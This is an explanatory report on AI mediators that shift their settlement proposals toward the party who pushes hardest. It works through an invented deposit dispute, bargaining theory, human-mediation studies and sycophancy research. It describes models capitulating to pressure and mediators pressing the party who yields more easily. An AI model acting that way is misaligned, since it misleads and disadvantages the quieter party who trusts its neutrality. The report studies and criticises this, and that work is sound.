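# How AI mediators respond to the more assertive party in a dispute

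## What it means for an AI mediator to give way to the more assertive party

An AI mediator is a language model that helps two or more people in a dispute reach an agreement of their own. Companies already sell such mediators for small disputes, using models whose training largely rewards satisfying one user at a time. A mediator deals with at least two people, who seldom push equally hard. One may write long messages, repeat a demand and lose his temper while the other states a position once and waits for an answer. The mediator gives way to the more assertive party when its proposals move towards what that person wants because of how hard he pushes. Here the "assertive party" is only the one who pushes harder and the "quieter party" the one who pushes less, and either may have the better case.

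This report is for people who set up, test or judge AI mediators. Its sections cover, in order, when insistence should count; how a mediator can press the person who yields more easily; why models yield and whom they serve; what experiments show about repetition, length and anger; who loses; and which tests, rules and training help.

### Mediation and arbitration

*MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) describes mediation as a voluntary and private process in which a neutral person helps the parties negotiate their own settlement. *Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024), an early evaluation of language models in dispute resolution, starts from much the same idea. The mediator cannot impose anything. *What happens at mediation*, a New Zealand government page from Tenancy Services about disputes over rented homes, says the mediator "can't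 decide anything for you". It lists the mediator's jobs, which include asking each side for its view, giving information on the law and making sure everyone has a say.

In arbitration, the parties hand the decision to a neutral arbitrator, who weighs what each side submits and issues an award. If the arbitration is binding, both sides must accept the award.

This difference changes how giving way affects the quieter party. If an arbitrator favours the more assertive side, the other side loses money and can do little about it, whereas in mediation the quieter party can still refuse the proposal. But a person who dislikes conflict, or who trusts the mediator to be neutral and so takes the proposal as a fair reading of the case, may well accept it.

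### Where language models do this work

Dyspute.ai, a company in New Hampshire, sells an AI mediator called Adri, which it rebuilt and relaunched in January 2026. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) describes the process, based on an interview with the founder, Renee Jackson. Each party first has an intake chat with Adri. The system summarizes each chat, the party corrects the summary, and the two sides exchange summaries. Adri then makes the first settlement proposal, so the parties avoid the usual argument over who should go first. Both vote to accept or reject it, and each can send Adri confidential feedback explaining the vote. The process can run to 15 proposals over seven days. It costs $299, and Jackson recommends it for two-party disputes worth less than $25,000. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, a later interview with her, includes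 a withheld security deposit among the typical cases.

Each side's feedback to the mediator is confidential, so the other side sees how it voted but not its reasons. Human mediators do something similar when they meet with each party separately, or caucus, which lets people be candid. But confidential feedback also gives a determined party up to 15 chances to try to sway the mediator in messages that the other side cannot read or answer.

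Adri also rewrites direct offers that a party drafts in hostile language, keeping the facts and removing the hostility. Jackson told LawNext that users can "rage type" and Adri will pick out the factual point. This spares the recipient the abuse, but the model has still processed the hostile draft, and it is unclear whether that affects its own next proposal. According to Mediation Magazine, the company also scores every message and proposal in real time for abusive language and proposal quality, and a human mediator overseeing a case can read all of it, including the private feedback. These checks are sensible, but there is no evidence yet that they work, as Jackson's pilot programmes were only starting to produce real case data at the time of the interview. The one comparison she described to LawNext was a class exercise in which seven groups of students used a human mediator and seven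 used an AI one on the same facts. Many of the students preferred the AI, but preference is a poor guide here because people may like a mediator for agreeing with them, which is the behaviour of concern.

Other companies use the word "mediation" more loosely. Proto's *Introducing Mediation* (2026) announces a mode in its customer-service software that reviews a whole case, such as one between a customer and a bank, and proposes a resolution to the staff handling it. This is closer to recommending an outcome than to helping the two sides agree on one.

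The main example in arbitration is the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which opened in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that turn on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both parties must opt in. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, they submit position statements, evidence and legal authorities, which the software summarises, and each party checks or edits the summary. The software then analyses the key issues and drafts an award. Despite the product's name, a human arbitrator makes the decision, reviewing and revising the draft before issuing the award. Neither party sees the draft or the analysis, so neither can argue with the software about its conclusions, but it still receives any long or indignant position statement they submit.

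The service is new, and the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 limit it to monetary claims and exclude binding arbitration in California. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that the service had issued no awards as of March 2026. The association's page credits it with resolving disputes 20 to 25% faster, but that figure must either date from after March or be based on something other than completed cases.

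### Rowan, Lee and a £1,000 deposit

This invented case is used as an example throughout. Rowan and Lee disagree about how to share a £1,000 deposit, and the evidence supports £500 each. Rowan demands £800 and will refuse less than £650. Lee asks for £550 but would accept £350. Rowan writes three times as much as Lee and says he is furious. The AI mediator starts with an even split, then moves to £650 for Rowan.

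| | Rowan gets | Lee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rowan's demand | £800 | £200 |
| Lee's proposal | £450 | £550 |
| What the evidence supports | £500 | £500 |
| The worst split Rowan would accept | £650 | £350 |
| The worst split Lee would accept | £650 | £350 |
| Where the mediator ends up | £650 | £350 |

Rowan will accept no less than £650, which leaves Lee with at most £350, the least Lee will take. They can therefore settle only if Rowan gets exactly £650, and the talks would fail if the mediator held to £500. By settling, Lee gets £150 less than the evidence supports. Lee might think that a fair price for being done with the matter, or might have accepted it only because the mediator proposed it as the neutral party.

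The opening positions also matter. Rowan opened at £800, £300 above what the evidence supports, while Lee opened at £450, only £50 below it. A mediator that simply split the difference would have settled on £625, taking £125 from Lee before anyone raised his voice.

### Pressure and new information

Pressure is anything a party adds to the conversation without adding a reason or a fact. Rowan applies it by insisting, by writing more and by showing displeasure. Insisting means repeating the demand, sometimes with more confidence, and a friend who joins the conversation only to agree with Rowan adds only more insistence. Writing more counts as pressure to the extent that the extra words repeat or pad what the mediator has already been told. Showing displeasure includes his fury, and would include sarcasm or a complaint that the mediator is biased with no specific example.

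New information is a fact, reason, need or priority that the mediator did not know about before and may properly act on. A dated photograph of the damage in dispute would be new information about who is owed what. The news that Rowan must pay a deposit on his next home by Friday would be new information about which deals would suit him, and a mediator might use it to suggest a quicker payment instead of a larger one. An arbitrator deciding who owes what would normally have to set the deadline aside.

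Some information that is new and true still falls outside what a mediator "may properly act on". Jackson told LawNext that Dyspute.ai has instructed Adri to ignore demographic and socioeconomic information about users, so a party's postcode could be new to the system but should not change its proposal.

Real messages mix information with pressure. Suppose Rowan writes that he has now explained this four times, that he is furious, and that the cleaning invoice is attached. The invoice is new information and the rest is pressure. A mediator handles the message well if it makes the same proposal it would have made had Rowan sent only the invoice. His refusal to go below £650 is also a mix. The first time he states it, the mediator learns something about which settlements are possible, but the fourth time it learns very little.

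### Sycophancy and capitulation

Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with or pleasing a person more than the facts or merits support. The full title of *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) calls it a boundary failure between "social alignment" (getting along with people) and "epistemic integrity" (keeping to what is true). *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the habit to preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people, or a model imitating them, rate more highly. It distinguishes sycophancy from truth-bias, the tendency to take statements as honest whether or not they are, and cites earlier work that found truth-bias rates of 67 to 99% in early language models.

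Capitulation is a narrower term for when a model abandons a position after pushback that brought no new information. *Agentic Scaffolding* defines a capitulation rate and measures it in models from three laboratories, comparing models that reason step by step before answering with similar models that do not. Capitulation under pressure lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points on average, so the models must have given up more right answers than wrong ones. The reasoning models drifted about as much as the others. However, accuracy can only be measured against a known right answer, and a dispute over how to split a deposit often has none that everyone accepts.

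Changing an answer after pushback is sometimes right, and a useful measure has to allow for that. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does so for reward models, which stand in for human raters during preference training. It added a user's remark about the probable answer to each question, then measured separately how often the remark moved a reward model from right to wrong and how often it moved one from wrong to right. Across five reward models and four sets of questions, models that had been right switched to wrong between about 12% and about 87% of the time. A model that ignored every remark would never make that switch, but it would also never be corrected when it was wrong, so the second rate matters as much.

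Those experiments have one user and no opponent. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the case of Rowan and Lee. It uses 60 disputes in 15 categories, each with a fixed set of objective facts and two accounts of them, one from each party's point of view. The researchers presented each dispute four ways, swapping which party was "me" and which "them", and which account came first, and recorded how strongly the model favoured "You" or "Them". A model that judged on content alone would favour the same party whichever label that party carried, so any difference when the labels are swapped measures a bias towards or against the user as such.

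That design isolates sycophancy in a dispute well, but only one disputant talks to the model and describes the other. In a mediation, Rowan and Lee are both users, so a bias towards the user does not determine which of them the model favours. Something else must decide that, and an obvious candidate is how hard each one pushes, though the 60 disputes do not test this.

### Why the mediator might have moved

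We cannot tell from the figure alone why the mediator proposed £650. At least four explanations fit, and more than one may be true.

The mediator may have moved to win approval, in the sense that it has learned to produce whatever makes a displeased person less displeased. Rowan is the one showing displeasure, so the proposals drift towards him, and they would have drifted towards Lee if Lee had been the furious one. Private channels could make this worse, since a mediator can then please each side separately. Mediation Magazine reports that Jackson has held back from offering users an estimate of how strong their claim is, partly because language models tend to be so optimistic about anyone's case.

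Or the mediator may have moved to get an agreement, and £650 was the only figure available. Rowan's refusal to go lower would then have caused the move, and his anger and long messages would have had no effect. Designers can build in a push towards agreement on purpose. Legal Futures' *Mediation platform offers warring parties £25 chatbot service* describes Molly, a British chatbot that asks both sides for financial offers, urges those who are far apart to keep going and asks those who are closer to make another bid. Molly had completed one full mediation at the time, so the example shows only a design choice. Settlement pressure, a push towards agreement for its own sake, falls on whoever is readier to move, in this case Lee.

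A third explanation is truth-bias. Rowan speaks three quarters of the words in the conversation and uses most of them to assert that he deserves more. A model prone to truth-bias may treat each assertion as a little more evidence, so that a claim made six times looks better supported than a claim made once. This would be a misjudgement of the facts rather than an attempt to please Rowan or settle quickly, and the mediator would make it just as readily if Rowan were polite.

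Finally, Rowan may have mentioned a need or priority in his many messages that Lee's short ones gave no hint of. A mediator that took it into account would have been doing its job without capitulating, even if Lee, who sees only the new proposal, finds that hard to believe. The £650 might still be a poor response to what Rowan said. If his trouble is the Friday deadline, more of Lee's money is only one way to meet it, and perhaps not the cheapest.

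## Deciding when a party's insistence should count

Four explanations fit the mediator's move to £650, but only one, that Rowan had mentioned a real need or priority, would justify it. To judge a mediator, we therefore need a standard for what should change its proposals. That standard must let strength of feeling count sometimes, because mediators are supposed to find out what each side cares about and build the deal around it.

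### Why caring more can be a reason to get more

The classic source for this approach is *Getting to Yes*, a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton. The LitCharts study guide to *Getting to Yes* lists its four main rules: separate the people from the problem, focus on interests rather than positions, look for options that benefit both sides, and base the agreement on objective criteria. A position is what someone demands, and an interest is the reason for demanding it. The University of Kentucky's lecture notes, *Getting to YES, Roger Fisher and William Ury*, give the standard example of two people who want the same orange, one for the fruit and the other for the peel to bake with. Both can have everything they need once somebody asks why they want it. The University of Utah's *Six guidelines for "getting to yes"* words this question plainly: "Why is this property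 important to you?"

If interests matter, it seems natural that stronger ones should matter more. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and choosing which friend to give it to. Anyone would consider, among other things, who would enjoy it most. Similarly, a mediator dividing a dead parent's belongings would do its job badly if it gave the piano to the child who planned to sell it and the car to the one who cannot drive.

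### Why strength of feeling is a poor guide

A mediator sees only expressions of feeling, which are easy to fake. Rowan can type that he is furious even if he isn't. Harsanyi thinks we can usually compare people's ordinary pleasures and misfortunes well enough, but he concedes that we can't judge some claims. If a group of people say they greatly enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may be unable to tell whether they do or are deceiving themselves.

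List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes the economist Lionel Robbins's 1932 claim that there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions, because neither can look into the other's mind. List argues that the evidence never fully settles such a comparison, but that we can still make one if, for instance, we assume a fixed link between something observable and how well off a person is. A mediator that gives ground to anger in effect treats anger as a measure of how well off a person is, and either party can exaggerate their anger at will.

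People also express the same feeling in very different ways. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom, and that a fair deal can be important for a person who does not specifically want one. Lee's position is far milder, but somebody who has lost most arguments in life may open at £550 and settle for £350 without seeming to mind.

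Finally, wanting something badly does not always give a person a strong claim to it. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that we seem to judge the urgency of people's claims more by objective standards than by the strength of their preferences, though he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive. A man might go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but that does not make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a hungry man's claim to help getting food. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who cares more that Ms B should not read a certain book than about whether he reads it himself. His stronger wish has less moral weight, since what she reads is her business. If Rowan most wants Lee not to come out ahead, that is no reason to give Rowan more money.

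John Rawls wrote, "Desires and wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice." The philosophical anthology *Preferences* quotes this line at the front, beside William James's opposing suggestion that any demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake. A mediator can accept much of both views if it distinguishes two kinds of intensity.

### What happens when Rowan's stake is multiplied by ten

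Overall intensity is how much Rowan cares about the dispute compared with Lee. Relative intensity is how much Rowan cares about one issue compared with another. To judge overall intensity, a mediator needs a common scale for both people's preferences. A mediator can judge relative intensity from Rowan's preferences alone. It is also harder to exaggerate, because Rowan can say that everything matters enormously to him but cannot rank every issue above all the others.

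The mathematician John Nash gave this distinction an exact form. In economics a utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers an outcome. As Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, explains, these numbers have no natural unit. If a function *u* describes someone's preferences, then *au* + *b* describes them equally well for any positive *a*. Nash set the value of no deal at zero for each person, which fixes *b* but leaves *a* free. He then asked what a reasonable solution should look like and imposed three conditions:

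- No other available deal is better for both people.
- Removing options that the two would not have chosen anyway does not change the result.
- If the situation is the same from both sides, both gain equally.

Only one rule meets all three, which is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two people's gains.

Suppose for now that Rowan and Lee each value every pound equally and get nothing if they fail to agree. If Rowan gets £*x* of the £1,000, the product is *x*(1,000 − *x*), which is largest when each gets £500. If Rowan then convinces the mediator that every pound means ten times as much to him, every possible product becomes ten times larger, so the £500 split still gives the largest one.

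Adding the two utilities instead of multiplying them gives a very different result. Before the exaggeration, every split totals 1,000, so all splits are tied under this rule. Afterwards, each pound moved from Lee to Rowan subtracts one unit from the total and adds ten, so the rule gives Rowan everything.

| Rowan gets | Lee gets | Product | Product, Rowan's utility × 10 | Sum | Sum, Rowan's utility × 10 |
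|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £500 | 250,000 | 2,500,000 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| £650 | £350 | 227,500 | 2,275,000 | 1,000 | 6,850 |
| £1,000 | £0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If Lee then claimed to care eleven times as much per pound, the sum would give everything to Lee. Harsanyi, who favoured adding utilities, said that they must all be in the same units first, and a mediator cannot check the units from an angry message. One response is the zero-one rule, which scores each person's worst outcome as zero and their best as one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thought this rule was the only way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied, and that it was unfair. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that Hausman did not show it to be the only way. The complaint about fairness is easy to understand, because the rule gives a person who barely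 cares the same weight as one who faces ruin.

The product rule is open to a similar complaint, but it does respond to a specific need. Suppose Rowan must pay £600 on Friday to secure his next home, and that securing it is worth another £1,000 to him. A £600 share gives a product of 1,600 × 400 = 640,000, the highest of any simple split, so the rule favours it. Claiming that the home is worth £10,000 would not increase his share. Claiming that he needs £800 would, but the mediator can ask to see the bill. Lee need not lose any money by meeting Rowan's need, since Rowan could take £600 now and pay £100 back next month.

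Nash assumed that both people are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows the other's tastes. Real disputants do not meet these conditions, but assuming equal skill is useful here because it shows roughly where the two would end up if neither could out-push the other. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived an alternative benchmark from four axioms of their own. It gives both people the same fraction of the most they could have got, and it also splits the £1,000 equally, regardless of Rowan's factor of ten.

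### Adding a bicycle

Relative priorities matter once there is more than one thing to divide. Suppose Rowan and Lee also own a bicycle, worth £300 to Lee and £100 to Rowan. If Lee takes it, the product is *x*(1,300 − *x*), which is highest when Rowan gets £650 in cash and Lee gets £350 and the bicycle. Each then gains £650 by their own valuation. If Rowan took the bicycle instead, an equal split would give each of them only £550.

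So Rowan may properly get £650, the same amount as in the original case, but here Lee gets the bicycle in return, which Lee values more than Rowan does. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also gives Lee the bicycle but puts Rowan's cash at about £596, so there is some room for reasonable disagreement about the amount.

Exaggerating a priority can backfire. If Rowan pretends that the bicycle is worth £500 to him, the product rule gives him the bicycle and £250. That is really worth £350 to him, which leaves him £300 worse off than if he had been honest. Understating a priority can help, though. If Lee pretends that the bicycle is worth only £110, Lee still gets it, along with £445 in cash, and gains £95 by lying. A mediator that considers trade-offs therefore has to watch for understatement as well as exaggeration.

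In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap possessions without money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so it goes to Bill, and Jack gets several of Bill's things in return. Divorces work in much the same way. NYU's *Adjusted Winner* page describes a procedure in which each person spreads 100 points over the issues. In its hypothetical example, Bob puts 60 points on alimony and 23 on sole custody, while Carol puts 25 on alimony and 65 on custody. The obvious trade is for Carol to have custody and Bob to get his way on alimony, and nobody needs to know which of them cares more about the divorce as a whole to find it.

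When the parties truly have only one thing to divide, they have no trade-offs to reveal, so a party's insistence can count only if it reflects a need the mediator can identify, like the payment due on Friday.

### What displeasure can tell a mediator

Anger is sometimes the first sign of a fact that nobody has mentioned. Rowan may be furious because Lee threw out his belongings, a harm the mediator did not know about. He may be panicking about Friday, or he may be about to give up on the talks. In each case the mediator has good reason to ask why he is upset, and the answer should decide whether the proposal changes.

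*Six Guidelines for "Getting to Yes"*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, similarly recommends that negotiators respond to a counterpart who pushes by asking clarifying questions, going back to interests and turning to objective standards instead of hitting back. If Rowan replies that he is angry because the offer is too low, the mediator has learned only that he dislikes the offer, which it could already tell from his rejecting it. If he keeps expressing the same anger after that, he is only adding pressure.

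The mediator should ask Lee an equivalent question. Otherwise only the person who complains gets a careful interview, and the mediator will discover only Rowan's needs. Its proposals would then drift in his favour, even though each step looked like a proper response to new information.

### When one party threatens to leave

A threat to walk out is harder to classify, because what a person can get without a deal is a fact about the negotiation, and often an important one. Program on Negotiation's *A Win-Win Situation* credits Fisher and Ury with the idea that a negotiator's greatest source of power is the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA.

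Nash's rule also takes into account what each party could get without an agreement. If having no deal is worth *R* pounds to Rowan and *L* pounds to Lee, the rule gives Rowan (1,000 + *R* − *L*)/2 pounds. If Rowan could get £300 without an agreement and Lee nothing, Rowan should get £650. Saying that he cares ten times as much doesn't change Rowan's share, but saying that he has a better alternative raises it if the mediator accepts the claim. Someone trying to manipulate a mediator that used this rule would therefore talk about leaving rather than act angry.

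The mediator therefore has to ask whether the threat is credible. Suppose that if the talks fail, a tribunal will follow the evidence and award each party £500, and that going there costs each of them £50. Each would then end up with £450 without a deal, and the formula gives £500 again. Rowan can still refuse anything below £650, but he would be giving up £500 to get £450. He might do it out of pride. The mediator can't tell a bluff from real stubbornness, and if it always moves when someone refuses, people will refuse more often.

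Suppose the threat is credible because a tribunal would hurt Lee more. Lee is paid by the hour and would lose £200 by going, while Rowan would lose £50. The formula gives Rowan £575 and Lee £425. One objection is that Lee's working hours have nothing to do with who is owed the deposit. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a similar objection from Rawls, who held that "threat advantage", along with wealth and political power, is not the basis of political justice. But Rawls was writing about the principles that govern a whole society, and it is not obvious that they apply to a private bargain. Lee may sensibly prefer £425 today to £300 after a hearing.

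I don't think a mediator can settle that question for them, but it can keep the two figures separate. It can tell Lee that the evidence supports £500 and what a tribunal would probably cost. If Rowan agrees, it can also tell Lee that Rowan says he will leave if offered less than £650. Lee can then knowingly accept less or refuse. The mediator should not offer £575 or £650 as its neutral view of the case, because Lee would then mistake a figure based on Rowan's threat for a finding about the deposit.

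### The "once and calmly" test

This suggests asking whether the mediator would have changed its position if the same party had made the same points once and calmly. If it would have, the change can be attributed to the content rather than the pressure, and otherwise to the pressure.

Applying it starts with listing what Rowan's messages add to what the mediator already knew. The list might be short: he wants £800, says he will refuse less than £650, has an invoice for cleaning, and has to pay £600 on Friday. The next step is to put these points in a single polite message and see what the mediator proposes. If it proposes £500 each with early payment, while Rowan's real messages got him £650, his insistence gained him £150.

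The test also shows when a mediator has penalised a party for being rude. If it would have given a polite Rowan £500 but gives a rude Rowan £450, it has responded to his tone. Similarly, if Lee, the quieter party, would have done better by angrily sending the same points four times, the mediator has penalised Lee for being quiet.

The University of Kentucky notes on Fisher and Ury include the old advice "Never yield to pressure, only to principle" and a reminder to be open to reason. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) describes a similar balance for judges, who must be open to persuasion without letting an advocate's greater skill decide the case.

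A proposal can pass the test and still be unfair, because the test detects only yielding to pressure. A mediator that simply split the difference between the opening demands would pass, and so would one that gave weight to an irrelevant detail stated calmly, such as a party's postcode.

### Acknowledging a feeling without conceding a term

A mediator that holds to £500 can still tell Rowan that it has read the invoice and understands he is angry. The University of Utah page includes two ideas for handling emotion that don't require anyone to give up money. It quotes Fisher and Ury's view that people who have expressed their emotions are more likely to work on the problem, and it describes a group of managers and union representatives who allowed only one person to get angry at a time.

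Language models have difficulty keeping their judgement under pressure while also acknowledging what the user feels. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who pushed back or steered towards a preferred answer, and scored the two separately. With an ordinary prompt, models abandoned a supported position under pressure in 33% of the conversations testing for sycophancy, on average. A prompt that put accuracy first cut this to 5%. But in the conversations testing acknowledgement, models ignored what the user had disclosed 20% of the time, up from 5%.

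The trade-off is not inevitable. A third prompt called for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and it cut sycophancy by about half or more on the four models tried without making them colder than before. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so the result shows that a model can be both firm and warm, but not that the same wording would work elsewhere.

Their conversations also had only one user. In a shared mediation, Lee reads the mediator's sympathetic words to Rowan and may take them for agreement. Naming the feeling without endorsing its cause helps. "You are angry about the cleaning" is safe enough, but "you have been treated badly" decides a disputed point in Rowan's favour. Lee deserves some acknowledgement too, even if Lee has shown little feeling.

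### Objections to the test

The most serious objection is that tone and content cannot always be separated. If Rowan writes that he is terrified of having nowhere to live, his fear is part of what he is telling the mediator, and a calm version that left it out would change the content. The calm version should therefore report the feeling as a fact, for example by stating that Rowan says he is frightened of losing the flat. The test is then whether displaying his fear got him more than reporting it would have.

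A party's insistence should perhaps count sometimes. If someone who never raises his voice suddenly does, that is better evidence of distress than his saying he is upset. A friend would notice the change, but a mediator that met Rowan an hour ago does not know how he normally writes, and he may have used another language model to write the angry message.

Experiments have not cleanly separated the effects of content and form either. In one of Suttle and Lillis's tests, two copies of the same model argued opposite sides of a real legal case before a model acting as judge, and only one copy had a summary of the lawyers' actual arguments. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, but mostly by small margins. Content clearly had some effect, but it is still unclear how much of the judges' persuadability was due to form. Two law graduates who picked the more persuasive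 argument in each of 180 pairs agreed on only 100. People who write calm versions of angry messages will probably disagree in close cases too, so it is worth having two people write them independently and treating the cases where they differ as unresolved.

A party can have good reason to repeat a point. If the mediator overlooked the invoice the first time, Rowan is right to mention it again, and the mediator is right to change its position when it takes the invoice into account. The test allows for this as long as a point counts as made "once" only when the mediator has understood it. A mediator that reaches on the fourth message the position it should have reached on the first was careless, but it did not give in to pressure.

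Mediators should not use the test to judge the parties, because it would then favour people who write well and keep their temper. Rowan may shout as much as he likes, and the test checks only whether his shouting changed the proposal. Whoever prepares the calm version may still miss what someone from a different background meant. Harsanyi expected our errors about other people's satisfactions to be greatest when their background differs from ours. Where possible, the party should check the calm version, as Adri's users already check its summaries.

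Finally, a model may give different answers to the calm and angry versions by chance. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order in which their judge models read the two sides, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model, though the order has no legal significance. A single difference between the two answers therefore proves little about a mediator, and only repeated comparisons can show that anger or repetition affects its answers.

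## Recognising pressure on the party who yields more easily

A mediator can pass the "once and calmly" test and still put pressure on Lee. Suppose Rowan politely says, in a single message, that he will take no less than £650. A mediator whose only aim is to close the case will propose £650, just as it would if Rowan were furious, so the test misses the pressure. The mediator chose that figure because Rowan refused to take less and Lee was ready to give way. Critics have long accused human mediators of working like this, and researchers have observed enough mediations to partly answer whether they do.

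### What a mediator that counts settlements would propose

A mediator that scores one point for a settlement and nothing for a failure, and has no other goal, can earn the point only by proposing £650 for Rowan, because both sides will accept no other split. Its calculation includes neither the evidence for an even split nor Rowan's temper.

Swapping the two minimums shows how this differs from a wish to please. If a quiet Lee refused anything under £650 and a furious Rowan would settle for £350, the same mediator would propose £650 for Lee, whereas a mediator trying to avoid displeasure would still favour Rowan.

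Real mediators have to guess the least each party would accept, and Rowan may be bluffing. Suppose the mediator estimates an 80% chance that Rowan would accept £500, a 100% chance that Lee would accept £500, and a 90% chance that Lee would accept £350.

| Rowan gets | Chance Rowan accepts | Chance Lee accepts | Chance of a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| £650 | 100% | 90% | 90% |

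So the mediator proposes £650, although it is fairly confident that Rowan is bluffing. If it thought Lee had only a 70% chance of accepting £350, a £500 proposal would be more likely to succeed. Lee would then get £150 more for seeming harder to satisfy, even though the evidence was the same.

A mediator with several rounds, like Adri with its 15 proposals, can propose £500 first and see whether Rowan accepts. That helps Lee if Rowan gives in before the mediator does. If the operator also rewards speed, the mediator has a reason to give in early.

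Minimums can also move, and much of a mediator's work is moving them. Suppose Lee's minimum is £450, which is what a tribunal would leave Lee after costs. The two minimums now add up to £1,100, and somebody has to come down by £100. If an hour of persuasion shifts Rowan by £20 and Lee by £100, the quickest way to settle is to spend the hour persuading Lee, even if the mediator thinks Lee has the better case.

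### Whom human mediators press

*Strategic Choice in Mediation* (Carnevale, 1986) describes four strategies. A mediator can look for a solution in the parties' common ground, add something to make agreement more attractive, leave the parties to sort it out, or press them to agree by reducing their alternatives. In this model, the choice depends partly on the mediator's own incentives, and mediators who mainly want any settlement press the parties to lower their hopes. Carnevale advised disputants to pick a mediator who values their aspirations, which is hard to do when a company supplies the mediator.

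Mediators can press people to settle without using money. *Mediator Settlement Strategies* (Silbey and Merry, 1986) drew on observations of more than 40 mediators in 175 sessions across a court programme, a community programme and a programme for family conflicts about adolescents. The mediators controlled the process and the issues, claimed authority for themselves, their task or their programme, and appealed to commitments and feelings that would encourage the parties to settle. Their styles ranged from something like bargaining to something like therapy. An appeal to be reasonable probably works best on people who care about being reasonable, so it may move only one side even when the mediator addresses both.

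The most direct evidence on which party mediators press harder is in The Jury Expert's *Civil Case Mediations Observations and Conclusions* (2009), James Wall and Suzanne Chan-Serafin's study of 62 civil mediations in two cities. An observer followed each mediation through every phase. The 29 mediators were lawyers and judges who had handled about 600 cases each on average, and they used more assertive techniques on plaintiffs than on defendants. The researchers' explanation is that plaintiffs usually concede more, so experienced mediators expect them to concede and push them harder. If the pushing produces concessions, it confirms the expectation.

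That fits the derivation, but the same mediators also pressed either side when it voiced high goals, so Rowan would have faced some pressure over his £800. Jeri Kagel, a trial consultant whose reply appears with the article, points out that plaintiffs usually name the first figure and can start as high as they like, while a silent defendant in effect starts at zero. The mediators may therefore have pressed plaintiffs because they asked for too much, not because they yielded easily. Kagel also objects that the article never defines its terms for the mediators' behaviour.

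The researchers were surprised to find no effect of the mediators' behaviour on whether cases settled. In 10 cases the talks stalled at once, and in 17 the parties agreed quickly with little help. In the other 35 the mediators' techniques did affect the parties, though sometimes the mediator was reacting to them. The result doesn't show whether pressure changed the price. A mediator could leave the settlement rate unchanged and still move £150 from Lee to Rowan.

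*The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, 1988) cites a 1983 study by Harnett and Wall, which found that mediators tend to recommend solutions favouring the side that has argued its position most vigorously. The paper mentions this finding in one sentence, to support a point about private meetings. The pattern could have several causes, including that the more vigorous side tends to have the better case.

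Other mediators have pressed the party who would not budge. Critics of divorce mediation had argued that it presses weaker parties, often wives, into accepting less than a court would give them. *Selective Facilitation* (Greatbatch and Dingwall, 1989) draws on tapes of 45 British sessions, covering 15 cases and three mediators, and closely analyses 13 minutes of one case. Paul wanted to sell both of the couple's houses to buy somewhere to live. Hazel wanted to stay in the family home with their two small children. The mediator wanted each of them to take one house, so she pressed Paul. The session ended with the houses still in dispute.

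She was pursuing her own idea of a good outcome, and it favoured the person most people would have called the weaker party. In an earlier paper on another session, Dingwall described a mediator who talked one party out of an offer the other would have accepted, in favour of a settlement that was probably more just. A mediator who cared only about reaching a settlement would have let the offer stand. Greatbatch and Dingwall say that mediators in their tapes regularly pushed for some options over others, but the tapes cover only three mediators from one service, so we cannot tell how common this is elsewhere or how often it favours the weaker side.

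### The veto, and what it is worth

The obvious defence of settlement pressure is that Lee can say no, and may be better off saying yes. In the version of the dispute where a tribunal hearing would leave Lee with only £300, £350 today is an improvement. On this view, a mediator who gets people to settle has helped them, and the settlement rate is a fair measure of the mediator's skill. *Inside the Caucus*, an analysis of one mediator's notes on more than 400 employment disputes, reports a settlement rate above 94% as evidence that mediation can be extremely effective.

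But the defence depends on what Lee would lose by refusing. If a hearing would leave Lee with £450, £350 is a poor deal unless Lee badly wants to be done with Rowan. The mediator that counts settlements proposes £650 for Rowan in both versions, and both settlements raise its success rate equally.

The veto also protects people only if they know their options. Coben (2015), in *Barnacles, Aristocracy and Truth Denial*, complains that settlement has become mediation's "prime directive" and that in litigated cases the parties are "literally locked away from one another". If the mediator tells Lee in private that Rowan will not move, Lee cannot tell whether the mediator tried to persuade him. Lee may accept £350 because it seems to be the only deal available, when it was just the easiest one to reach.

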